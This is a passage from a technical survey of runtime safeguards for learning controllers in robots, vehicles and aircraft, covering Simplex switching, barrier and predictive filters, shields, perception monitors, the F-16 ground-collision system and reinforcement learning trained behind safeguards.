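Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot two fallback controllers, one set to drive at 1 metre per second and one at 1.5. The slower one can recover from more positions, and the faster one recovers more quickly. The safeguard allows a command if either could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery it can switch from the slower controller to the faster one but never back, so it cannot oscillate between them.

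In 1,000 simulated runs with only the faster fallback, the main controller had strayed an average of 0.39 metres from the path when the safeguard took over. With both fallbacks available, this distance rose to 0.44 metres, and the average recovery time rose from 2.3 to 2.5 seconds.

On the physical robot, this gain came with more violations. With ten-period prediction, all three violations occurred in the 43 interventions where both fallback controllers were available, and none occurred in the 86 where only one was. The violations happened when the safeguard switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery.

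Jäger and colleagues then predicted twelve periods ahead in three runs on an urban track, with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver as the main controller. The network needed about one brief intervention per run, and the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres.

Adhikary and Dey consider a different limit, the share of a processor that the fallback controllers may use. They design several controllers that run at different rates, each of which must bring the system back by a set deadline. Changing rates can make a system unstable even if every controller is stable on its own, so they allow only changes that keep recovery as fast as required.

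Hazards can also call for conflicting manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. A modular safeguard that deals with the most critical danger first may pull up and cross the boundary. An integrated safeguard can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

### Filtering with control barrier functions

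Filters need a rule for how much of a command to change. The most common one uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set. For the delivery vehicle, h is the spare gap:

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b) − e

At 13.5 metres and 10 metres per second, h is 1 metre. The filter limits how fast h can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, the condition is the same as Nagumo's, since h may not fall there. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum allowed rate decreases closer to the edge.

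At each control step, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u<sub>proposed</sub>‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and the actuator limits

Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. For a control-affine system, in which the state's rate of change depends linearly on the command, the problem is a quadratic program that standard solvers solve quickly.

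The delivery vehicle has only one command, its acceleration u, so the answer fits on one line. Differentiating h gives dh/dt = −v − (τ + v/b)u. With α(h) = kh, where k is a constant, the condition becomes:

u ≤ (kh − v)/(τ + v/b)

At 13.5 metres, this becomes u ≤ (k − 10)/2.2. If k is 10 per second, the largest permitted acceleration is 0, which matches the filter's output in the opening example, and the vehicle may use up its whole spare metre in one 0.1-second step.

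At the next step h is 0, and the filter has to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. Its intervention is then almost as abrupt as that of a switching design, only a tenth of a second later. A smaller k makes it start earlier and act more gently, as these values for a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second show:

| k (per second) | Gap at which the filter starts to limit an acceleration of 2 m/s² | Largest acceleration allowed at 13.5 m |
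|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 m | 0 |
| 5 | 15.4 m | −2.3 m/s² |
| 2 | 19.7 m | −3.6 m/s² |

The function h must meet two requirements. First, the command must affect its rate of change. The filter could not enforce the condition if h were the gap d alone, because the rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u. Second, at every point in the safe set, some command within the actuator limits must satisfy the condition. This holds on a dry road because the filter never needs the full 5 metres per second squared of braking. On a wet road, where the brakes manage only 2.5, there may be no such command. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, even though the basic filter does not use one.

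When nobody can write down a suitable h, the filter can simulate a fallback manoeuvre from the current state and calculate how changing the current command would shift each point on the simulated path. It then chooses the smallest correction that keeps the path safe. This requires a smooth fallback controller and more computation at every step.

The Robotarium is a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet. Users submit their own code for a group of small robots, so each submission is in effect a new controller. The operators cannot practically verify every submission, so they use the same barrier filter for all of them. The filter prevents collisions between robots while changing the users' commands as little as possible. The robots plan with a very simple model of motion, which makes the safe set easy to find.

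### Predictive filters and shields

A barrier filter optimises only the present command. A predictive filter looks for a whole series of commands that begins as close as possible to the proposed one and leads the system to safety:

choose u<sub>0</sub>, …, u<sub>N−1</sub> to minimise ‖u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>proposed</sub>‖², subject to the model of motion, the safety rules at every step, and a final state in the backup set

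The filter applies u<sub>0</sub> and repeats the calculation at the next step. If it finds no solution at that step, it can continue with the previous series, much as Black-Box Simplex does with its stored plan. The filter can plan different manoeuvres, so it could steer around the lorry if there were room.

The plan has to be long enough to reach the backup set. From 10 metres per second, the delivery vehicle needs two seconds to stop, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the backup set contained only stopped vehicles, a filter that planned only 10 steps ahead would find no solution at that speed, even on an empty road. Longer plans take more computation, and for nonlinear systems the solver may miss a solution that exists. Mehmood and colleagues make this objection to safeguards that rely on online optimisation.

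For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as "accelerate", "hold speed" and "brake", engineers can build a shield, essentially a table of the permitted actions in each state. They divide the states into a finite number of cells and remove every cell that breaks a rule. They then remove each cell from which every action could lead to a removed cell, and repeat this until no more cells qualify for removal. In the cells that remain, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell. It can give the controller the permitted actions before the controller chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards.

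Larger cells can make the shield more cautious. With gap cells half a metre wide, the delivery vehicle at 13.5 metres falls in the cell from 13.5 to 14. Holding speed leaves at least 12.5 metres, so the shield permits it. With cells one metre wide, the shield must allow for a gap of only 13 metres. Holding speed could then leave 12 metres, so the shield permits only braking.

Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events if engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. But the method needs a finite set of states and actions, as Phan and colleagues point out, so engineers have to divide a continuous system into cells. The guarantee is only as good as that division, and the number of cells grows as rapidly as in grid-based reachability.

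### Comparing the designs

The main difference between the designs is when engineers do the difficult work:

| Design | Main work before use | Work at each step | Typical intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | Prove the fallback controller and its recoverable region | Predict one step and check a region | Abrupt switch |
| Black-Box Simplex | Verify the checker and find a first safe plan | Build and check a full recovery plan | Abrupt switch to a stored plan |
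| Barrier filter | Find a valid function h | Solve a small optimisation problem | Gradual or abrupt, depending on α |
| Predictive filter | Find a backup set | Optimise a whole series of commands | Smallest correction the solver can find |
| Shield | Compute the table of permitted actions | Look up the current cell | Replaces or rules out an action |

A region check takes very little computing time. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues measured at most 0.4 microseconds for the instability index and 3.1 microseconds for the switching logic. The neural controller's full cycle, including communication, took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. Jäger and colleagues recorded an average of 0.028 milliseconds for their decision module over 81,749 decisions, with a worst case of 4.13 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond period.

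Checking a plan takes longer. Mehmood and colleagues needed about 2 milliseconds to calculate every position that seven robots might reach under small disturbances. Their robots had simple linear dynamics, and nonlinear systems can take far longer. The worst-case time matters more than the average, because a safeguard that responds too late does not protect the system. Jäger and colleagues object to filters for this reason. They argue that if the system is not control-affine, the optimisation can become non-convex, which makes it difficult to guarantee when the solver will finish.

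**Abrupt and oscillating control.** Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chatter, but Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness of filters because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off.

For the delivery vehicle, the constant k explains much of this disagreement. If sensor noise shifts the measured gap by 0.5 metres, the filter's limit on acceleration moves by 2.3 metres per second squared when k is 10, but by less than 0.5 when k is 2. A filter with a gentle α and a good sensor acts smoothly, but one that intervenes only at the last moment can shake the vehicle almost as much as a switch does.

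Blending, a compromise between the two families, mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight as danger increases. The resulting command changes smoothly, but a mixture of two sensible commands can be a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the commands may cancel out. Jäger and colleagues note that this makes blending hard to prove safe.

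A switching design can lose more performance than a filter because it can use only the states from which its particular fallback controller recovers. A filter can use any state from which some command keeps the system safe. If the delivery vehicle brakes fully from 13.5 metres, it stops 3.5 metres from the lorry, but a filter lets it approach to about half a metre.

But a filter can intervene earlier than a switching design. With k at 2, the filter starts to restrict the vehicle at 19.7 metres, while the switching design intervenes at about 14 metres. Hobbs and colleagues compared both types on a similar problem, an object accelerating towards a barrier, and found the filters slightly more cautious because of α.

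Late, forceful intervention was the right choice for the F-16 system. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

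**Need for an accurate model.** Every design predicts motion, but some tolerate larger prediction errors. Suppose the delivery vehicle's brakes slow it at only 4.6 metres per second squared instead of 5, and the delay and the sensor error are both at their limits. A vehicle that starts braking at 13.5 metres stops with 0.13 metres to spare, but one that holds its speed until 12.5 metres, as the filter allows, hits the lorry at nearly 3 metres per second. Engineers can protect a filter against this with a larger margin, but they then lose some of the performance they chose it for.

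Classic Simplex is usually the easiest design to justify when a simple, proven emergency manoeuvre exists and interventions are rare. A filter suits a system that often works near its limits, such as a crowd of robots, if engineers can find a valid h. Black-Box Simplex is useful when good fallback controllers exist but nobody can prove them safe, and the computer is fast enough to check their plans.

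### When a safeguard is the wrong tool

A safeguard adds cost, parts that can fail, evidence to collect for certification and targets for a cyberattack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller by ordinary testing or exhaustive analysis. They also see little reason for one in a system that is not critical to safety or its mission.

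Safeguards also cannot ensure that a system completes its task. Abate and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which a system violates at a definite moment, from liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. A safeguard can stop a delivery vehicle from entering a forbidden street or visiting its stops in the wrong order. To guarantee that the parcel eventually arrives, the safeguard would have to be able to make the delivery itself, so engineers would face the original problem of designing a controller.

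The most serious case is a system with no safe fallback action. In the artificial pancreas, the most the safeguard can do is stop the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin already delivered or raise blood glucose directly. Phan and colleagues' safeguard therefore has to predict, before each dose, whether glucose would stay above the lower limit of 4 millimoles per litre if the pump then stopped. If the model predicts the patient's response incorrectly, the error may become apparent only when the safeguard has no useful action left.

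Stopping the pump also does nothing to lower high glucose. The study's safe range extends up to 11 millimoles per litre, but the safeguard guarantees only the lower limit. The learning controller still has to keep glucose below the upper limit, so engineers have to test whether each new version can do so.

Other systems lack a safe fallback only some of the time. The F-16 system does not start its manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre to work. This safeguard would not protect a learning controller that flew the aircraft at those times, so the evidence of safety would have to come from the controller itself.

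## Checking that the safeguard itself works

A safeguard's guarantee is conditional. The delivery vehicle stops short of the lorry only if its sensors, brakes, computer and monitor perform as the engineers assumed. There are five main conditions:

| Condition | How engineers check it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate is within its error bound | Compare it with surveyed positions before use and with other sensors during use | Sensors disagree, or nothing shows until the crash |
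| The model predicts the motion | Compare predicted and measured stopping distances, with full loads and on wet roads | The vehicle stops later than predicted |
| The safeguard responds in time | Calculate the worst-case computing time and test with the processor fully loaded | A separate timer detects a missed deadline |
| The fallback controller and its actuators work | Prove or test recovery from the edge of the safe set, and test the brakes regularly | Often nothing shows until the first emergency |
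| The controller's faults do not disable the safeguard | Trace everything the two share, and inject faults into the controller | Both fail at once |

A broken fallback can stay hidden for months, because a vehicle that drives well may not need full braking in that time. Suppose a brake fault arises on average once in 1,000 days. The vehicle then lacks a working fallback about 0.05 per cent of the time if the brakes are tested every day, and about 1.5 per cent if they are tested every 30 days.

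Testing whether the monitor fails independently of the learning controller is harder. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in a million. But if they share a camera, low sun might dazzle it, so that the monitor fails on a tenth of the demands where the controller fails. Both would then fail on 1 demand in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Assessors therefore need to know how often the monitor fails when the controller does, and retraining can change that rate.

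### Proving the switching logic

The switching logic is usually the easiest part to verify, because it is short and has an exact specification. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general version of it at NASA's Langley Research Center. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems, or drones.) They used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. To apply their result to a particular design, an engineer has to prove three statements:

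1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition holds.
2. While the untrusted controller is in charge, the system stays safe, and the handover condition holds whenever the monitor's condition fails.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

A design that returns control to the untrusted controller needs a fourth proof showing that the monitor's condition holds again when control returns. As with classic Simplex, the proofs still apply after the controller is retrained, but only if the retrained controller stays within the limits the proofs assume, such as a maximum speed.

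Slagel and colleagues did not assume that the monitor watches the system continuously. It checks at intervals of at most τ seconds, and the system may cross the switching line just after a check. In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other and the fallback controller moves one of them sideways. If D is the required separation, V the maximum speed and A the sideways acceleration, the untrusted controller may stay in charge while the distance between the drones exceeds:

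D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With a separation of 50 metres, a top speed of 20 metres per second and an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the switching distance is 254 metres if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 290 metres if it checks once a second. In another example, with one drone following another, the attempt to prove safety showed that the design needed an upper limit on τ.

These proofs take the positions of both drones as given. On a real aircraft, sensors and software have to supply them.

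### Why perception is the weak point

Suppose the delivery vehicle's vision network does not recognise the parked lorry and reports the next obstacle 60 metres away. The monitor calculates correctly that 60 is more than 12.5 and allows the vehicle to accelerate. The fallback controller would have braked in time, but nothing triggers it.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) observes that traditional monitors often assume that the state estimate is reliable. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is a poor assumption for cars, where perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. Proving the perception software correct is unrealistic. Developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, so there is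 no specification to prove the software against. The proof would also take an enormous amount of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that giving the monitor its own, simpler perception does not work for cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it does not intervene needlessly) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three. For example, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor that treats these as obstacles brakes on an empty road, and a crude filter may remove a real obstacle along with the snow. A filter good enough to tell snow from obstacles may be too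 complex to verify.

### Certified Control: evidence from the controller

Jackson and colleagues' solution, Certified Control, relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The main controller has to supply a certificate with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that support the action. The sensor signs these readings cryptographically so that the controller cannot invent any. The monitor only checks whether the evidence is good enough and does not interpret the scene.

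To drive straight ahead, the controller selects lidar points that show a clear path. Each point is evidence of an unobstructed line from the sensor to the place where the laser pulse was reflected. The monitor makes three checks:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- Neighbouring points are no farther apart than a set limit.

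If a certificate passes, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can leave out snowflakes, since enough points usually remain between them. If it leaves out a real obstacle, it leaves a hole in the pattern, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using paper confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the path was clear apart from the confetti. They then altered the controller to filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates. The team proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand; the controller and its libraries had 2,162 lines. An automated solver checked the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

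The guarantee covers only what the points can show. A paper bag and a rock of the same size produce the same hole, and a thin or slanting object may fit between the points. The gaps also widen with distance. If a lidar's scan lines are 2 degrees apart, they are about 0.44 metres apart at 12.5 metres, the delivery vehicle's stopping distance on a dry road. At 22.5 metres, its stopping distance on a wet road, they are 0.79 metres apart, so the vehicle could miss a larger object lying across its path. The guarantee also depends on the sensors and actuators working.

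Certified Control limits what an update can break. A retrained controller cannot get a blocked path approved by misreading the scene, but it may stop producing good certificates for clear paths, and the vehicle will then brake unnecessarily. The design also requires a controller that can supply sensor evidence for its actions, which a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not be able to do.

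### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

Another approach accepts a simple second detector and limits the vehicle to conditions in which that detector is reliable. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design of this kind, Perception Simplex. Its safety layer finds obstacles by grouping lidar points geometrically, without machine learning. An analysis of the method shows that it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

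y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres for the delivery vehicle. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle half a metre high from 20 metres away, which is far enough to stop from 13 metres per second (47 km/h) on a dry road. For an obstacle 0.3 metres high, that distance falls to 10 metres, so the vehicle could travel at no more than 8.8 metres per second (32 km/h) if it had to stop for one.

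Perception Simplex brakes the vehicle to a full stop when the main system misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical. The safety layer has no lane information, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane estimate. The vehicle then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and does not respond to anything farther to the side.

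Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified output. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They rule out a shared preprocessing step, for example, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and the safety layer.

In the CARLA driving simulator, they made the network miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times in each of two situations:

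| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a collision, obstacle in the next lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | 10 | 1 | 7 |

In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the route planner information about the missed obstacle and let it propose a new path before the safeguard took over. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

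The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that obstacles stand still or move away, and that the lane estimate is correct. Bansal and colleagues' analysis shows that when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is at least as likely to fail as Perception Simplex, and usually more likely. If the lorry is in the vehicle's lane and the network places it in the next one, Perception Simplex brakes, while Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless argue that the lane assumption does not reduce safety, because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway.

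Both estimates came from one neural network using the same camera and lidar data, so bad input or a bad update could affect both. The lane detector is in effect part of the safeguard, so engineers would have to check it again after each retraining.

### Learned monitors

Some monitors are neural networks that predict when another network is likely to be wrong. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues built one for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur to 4,110 images, which produced 25 sets and 102,750 images in total. They then measured the sign reader's accuracy on each set and labelled the set accordingly. The labels were "normal operation" for accuracy of at least 70 per cent, "reduced speed" for 40 to 70 per cent, and, for anything below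 40 per cent, a label meaning that the car should stop driving itself. A second network learned to predict the label from a single image.

The monitor labelled 92 per cent of the test images correctly. At ten images a second, that is nearly one mistake every second. The 92 per cent figure may be too high. The team split the degraded images at random, so differently blurred copies of the same photograph probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk images before giving a warning. Waiting for five in a row takes about 0.4 seconds, during which the delivery vehicle travels another 4 metres.

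The labels depend on the accuracy of one sign reader. If a retrained version is more accurate in haze and less accurate with blur, the old labels are wrong. Vardal and colleagues' process includes making new monitors after retraining.

Many other learned monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues warn that this differs from detecting errors, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

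### Several monitors around one network: the taxiing demonstration

Engineers can also combine sensors and methods that fail for different reasons. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line. Three monitors estimated the same distance with conventional algorithms:

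- One used the velocity measured by GPS to calculate how far the aircraft had moved.
- One found the painted line in camera images by detecting edges and patterns.
- One used acceleration measurements from inertial sensors when the other two were unavailable.

A fourth monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data, which helped decide when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after an intervention. A selector continually chose the monitor with the most reliable estimate, and a second component commanded the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the command logic from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

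The engineers deliberately trained the network badly so that it would make errors. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and they trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the parts work together, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

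The monitors were also not fully independent. The vision monitor corrected the GPS position, and one of those two supplied the starting point for the inertial monitor, so a vision error could spread to all three. Inertial estimates also drift quickly. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

Cofer asks whether the monitors and the fallback can be simpler to verify than the network. A painted line on a runway is a favourable case because older algorithms can find it. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that detecting pedestrians in camera images taken in uncontrolled surroundings requires deep neural networks.

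*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a similar taxiing system in which the monitor chooses between two neural networks. In simulation, the first network was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, and the second was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those places, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable. The map of where dirt is dangerous came from simulating these two networks, so it would need redoing if either changed.

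*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) takes a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares redundant signals to find one that does not fit. The network estimates an uncertainty for each visual feature it detects, and the monitor uses these uncertainties to test whether the features are consistent. The test works only if the uncertainties are realistic, so engineers would have to check them again after retraining the network.

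### False alarms as a hazard

A needless intervention can cause an accident. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes fully for a snowflake. A car is following 8 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if the car then brakes just as hard, it hits the delivery vehicle at a relative speed of 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h).

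Real emergencies are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber them. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second, with one false alarm per million decisions, will stop the vehicle needlessly about 36 times in 1,000 hours of driving. If the safeguard prevents the one crash the controller alone would have had in that time, but one of the 36 needless stops causes another, the vehicle is no safer overall.

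Engineers can reduce the danger by using a milder response when the threat is less certain, as the taxiing system does with its slow command. If the delivery vehicle brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the car behind stays more than 4 metres away. But the vehicle then needs 27.5 metres to stop instead of 12.5, so the monitor has to detect the obstacle much earlier.

Requiring a condition to persist also removes brief false alarms. In He and Schumann's example, the image must stay poor for at least 10 seconds before the system changes networks. That delay may be acceptable for choosing between two working networks, but it is far too long for emergency braking.

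Developers can estimate before deployment how often a safeguard will intervene. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives monitors for a taxiing system and uses the perception network's measured errors to calculate how often they would trigger. A new network has different errors, so developers would have to repeat the estimate. Vardal and colleagues share the F-16 pilot's worry that people may turn off or ignore a monitor that often gives false warnings.

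### The record of the F-16 system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has been in service since 2014 and has one of the best-documented operational records of any safeguard. In the May 2016 incident, the student pilot did not respond to the cockpit's warnings or to his instructor's three calls to recover. The system started its manoeuvre at about the time of the third call. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

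Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An earlier count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* was 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also counts 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s saved by ground collision avoidance. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

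These saves are strong evidence that the system works when pilots need it, but working out its coverage also requires counting the ground collisions it failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities.

The U.S. Air Force requires the system to activate only when it has to prevent a ground collision. It therefore waits until the last moment, to meet its designers' 1.5-second limit, and pilots can override it. Waiting protects pilots from nuisance activations but leaves little room for errors in the aircraft's position or the terrain map.

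The F-16 record shows that a simple, verified safeguard can rescue an aircraft from a human pilot, a controller that nobody can verify. It is weaker evidence for safeguards around learning controllers. Auto GCAS locates the ground using precise navigation and a stored terrain map, so it does not have to recognise obstacles in camera images. Trained pilots also rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, and they do so for known reasons such as unconsciousness, disorientation or distraction. A learning controller might approach the limits far more often, or at attitudes and speeds from which engineers never tested the recovery, and an update could abruptly change how it does so.

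## Letting the controller learn behind the safeguard

A controller can learn by trial and error behind a verified safeguard, which intervenes when a mistake would otherwise cause a crash. A team using this approach has to decide whether the safeguard should be active during training, and whether the controller should keep learning in service or change only through tested releases.

### Training with the safeguard on or off

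In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways of combining this process with a safeguard:

- Train without the safeguard and add it only in use. This is simple, but the controller may never learn to act safely.
- Keep the safeguard active during training. Exploration is safer, but the controller may come to rely on being corrected.
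- Keep it active and also use the corrections as a training signal, for example as a penalty, so that the controller learns to propose safe actions.

Suppose the delivery vehicle trains in a simulator with a switching safeguard, and its controller proposes to accelerate towards the parked lorry. The safeguard brakes, the vehicle stops in time, and the reward function scores a safe stop. The controller would have earned the same score by proposing to brake, so it may keep proposing to accelerate and rely on the safeguard to stop the vehicle.

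### Recording an overridden action

The training algorithm learns from records of actions and their results, so the team has to choose which action to record after an override. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using the executed action to train the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates how good each action is. Otherwise, when the controller proposes accelerating and the safeguard brakes instead, the critic attributes the result of braking to accelerating.

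In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) say that whether to train on the proposed action or the executed one depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current controller's own choices, so they need the proposed action. The controller then in effect learns to drive a vehicle that brakes by itself near obstacles. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by any controller, so they can use either. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the proposed action to train the controller and the executed action to train a model of how the system moves. It also subtracts the distance between the two actions from the reward.

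Recording the wrong action can ruin training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a pendulum for 200 steps. With PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, recording the executed action produced controllers that needed about 28 interventions per run. When run without the safeguard, these controllers kept the pendulum within its limits for only 65 steps on average. With SAC, an off-policy algorithm, recording the executed action did no harm on this task.

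Neural Simplex records both actions and pairs the proposed one with its simulated result, which helps only if the simulator is accurate.

### Taking the safeguard away after training

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each final controller 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it. Besides the pendulum, they used simulated spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit fell as it approached. In some set-ups, the controller lost points each time the safeguard intervened.

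These are the success rates for PPO with a switching safeguard that simulates its fallback manoeuvre:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard | Success without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

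Dependence also varied between controllers that differed only in their random seed. A team that retrains with the same set-up can therefore get a dependent controller even if the previous version was independent, so it has to repeat the test for each version.

A controller can depend on its safeguard even if its success rate barely drops without it. In a 2D docking task, controllers trained behind a safeguard that used a precomputed safe set, but without a penalty, succeeded in 85 per cent of runs with the safeguard and 83 per cent without it. Without the safeguard, however, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, compared with about one step per run for controllers trained with the penalty.

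Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a safeguard and penalising the controller for breaking safety rules. If training has to be safe, they recommend a safeguard with a penalty for interventions. They also found that switching safeguards with precomputed sets were better for learning than filters. A switch intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the controller more room to explore.

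Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the size of the penalty. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, behind a predictive filter that kept it inside position, speed and angle limits. The limits cut off the outer 5 per cent of the course, so perfect tracking was impossible with the filter on. The penalty was a weight multiplied by the square of the correction. The maximum score was 250:

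| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for broken limits | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The controller with the highest score with the filter on was almost useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the score by about 3 points, although results without the filter still varied widely between runs. Even at the higher weight, all the controllers still broke the limits when the filter was off.

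With the filter, the drone also broke its limits in only 0.2 per cent of training steps, compared with 83 per cent when it trained with no filter or penalty. That difference is reason enough to use the filter when training on real hardware. The case is weaker in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. On a real drone, the best filter-trained controller scored 316 out of 375, while one trained with only a penalty for broken limits scored 312.

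*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a filter that always keeps it in the safe set can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. The proof covers the controller and filter together, so it doesn't rule out the controller becoming dependent on the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not regard dependence as a problem if the filter always stays on. But a dependent controller needs the safeguard more often. If the safeguard has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 and the controller needs it once in 1,000 hours, it will fail when needed about once in a million hours. If a dependent controller needs it ten times an hour, the same safeguard will fail about once in 100 hours, or 10,000 times as often.

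### Frozen releases or learning in use

With frozen releases, assessors approve a fixed set of parameters, and their tests apply to the exact software every vehicle will run. Developers can also remove bad data before it affects the controller.

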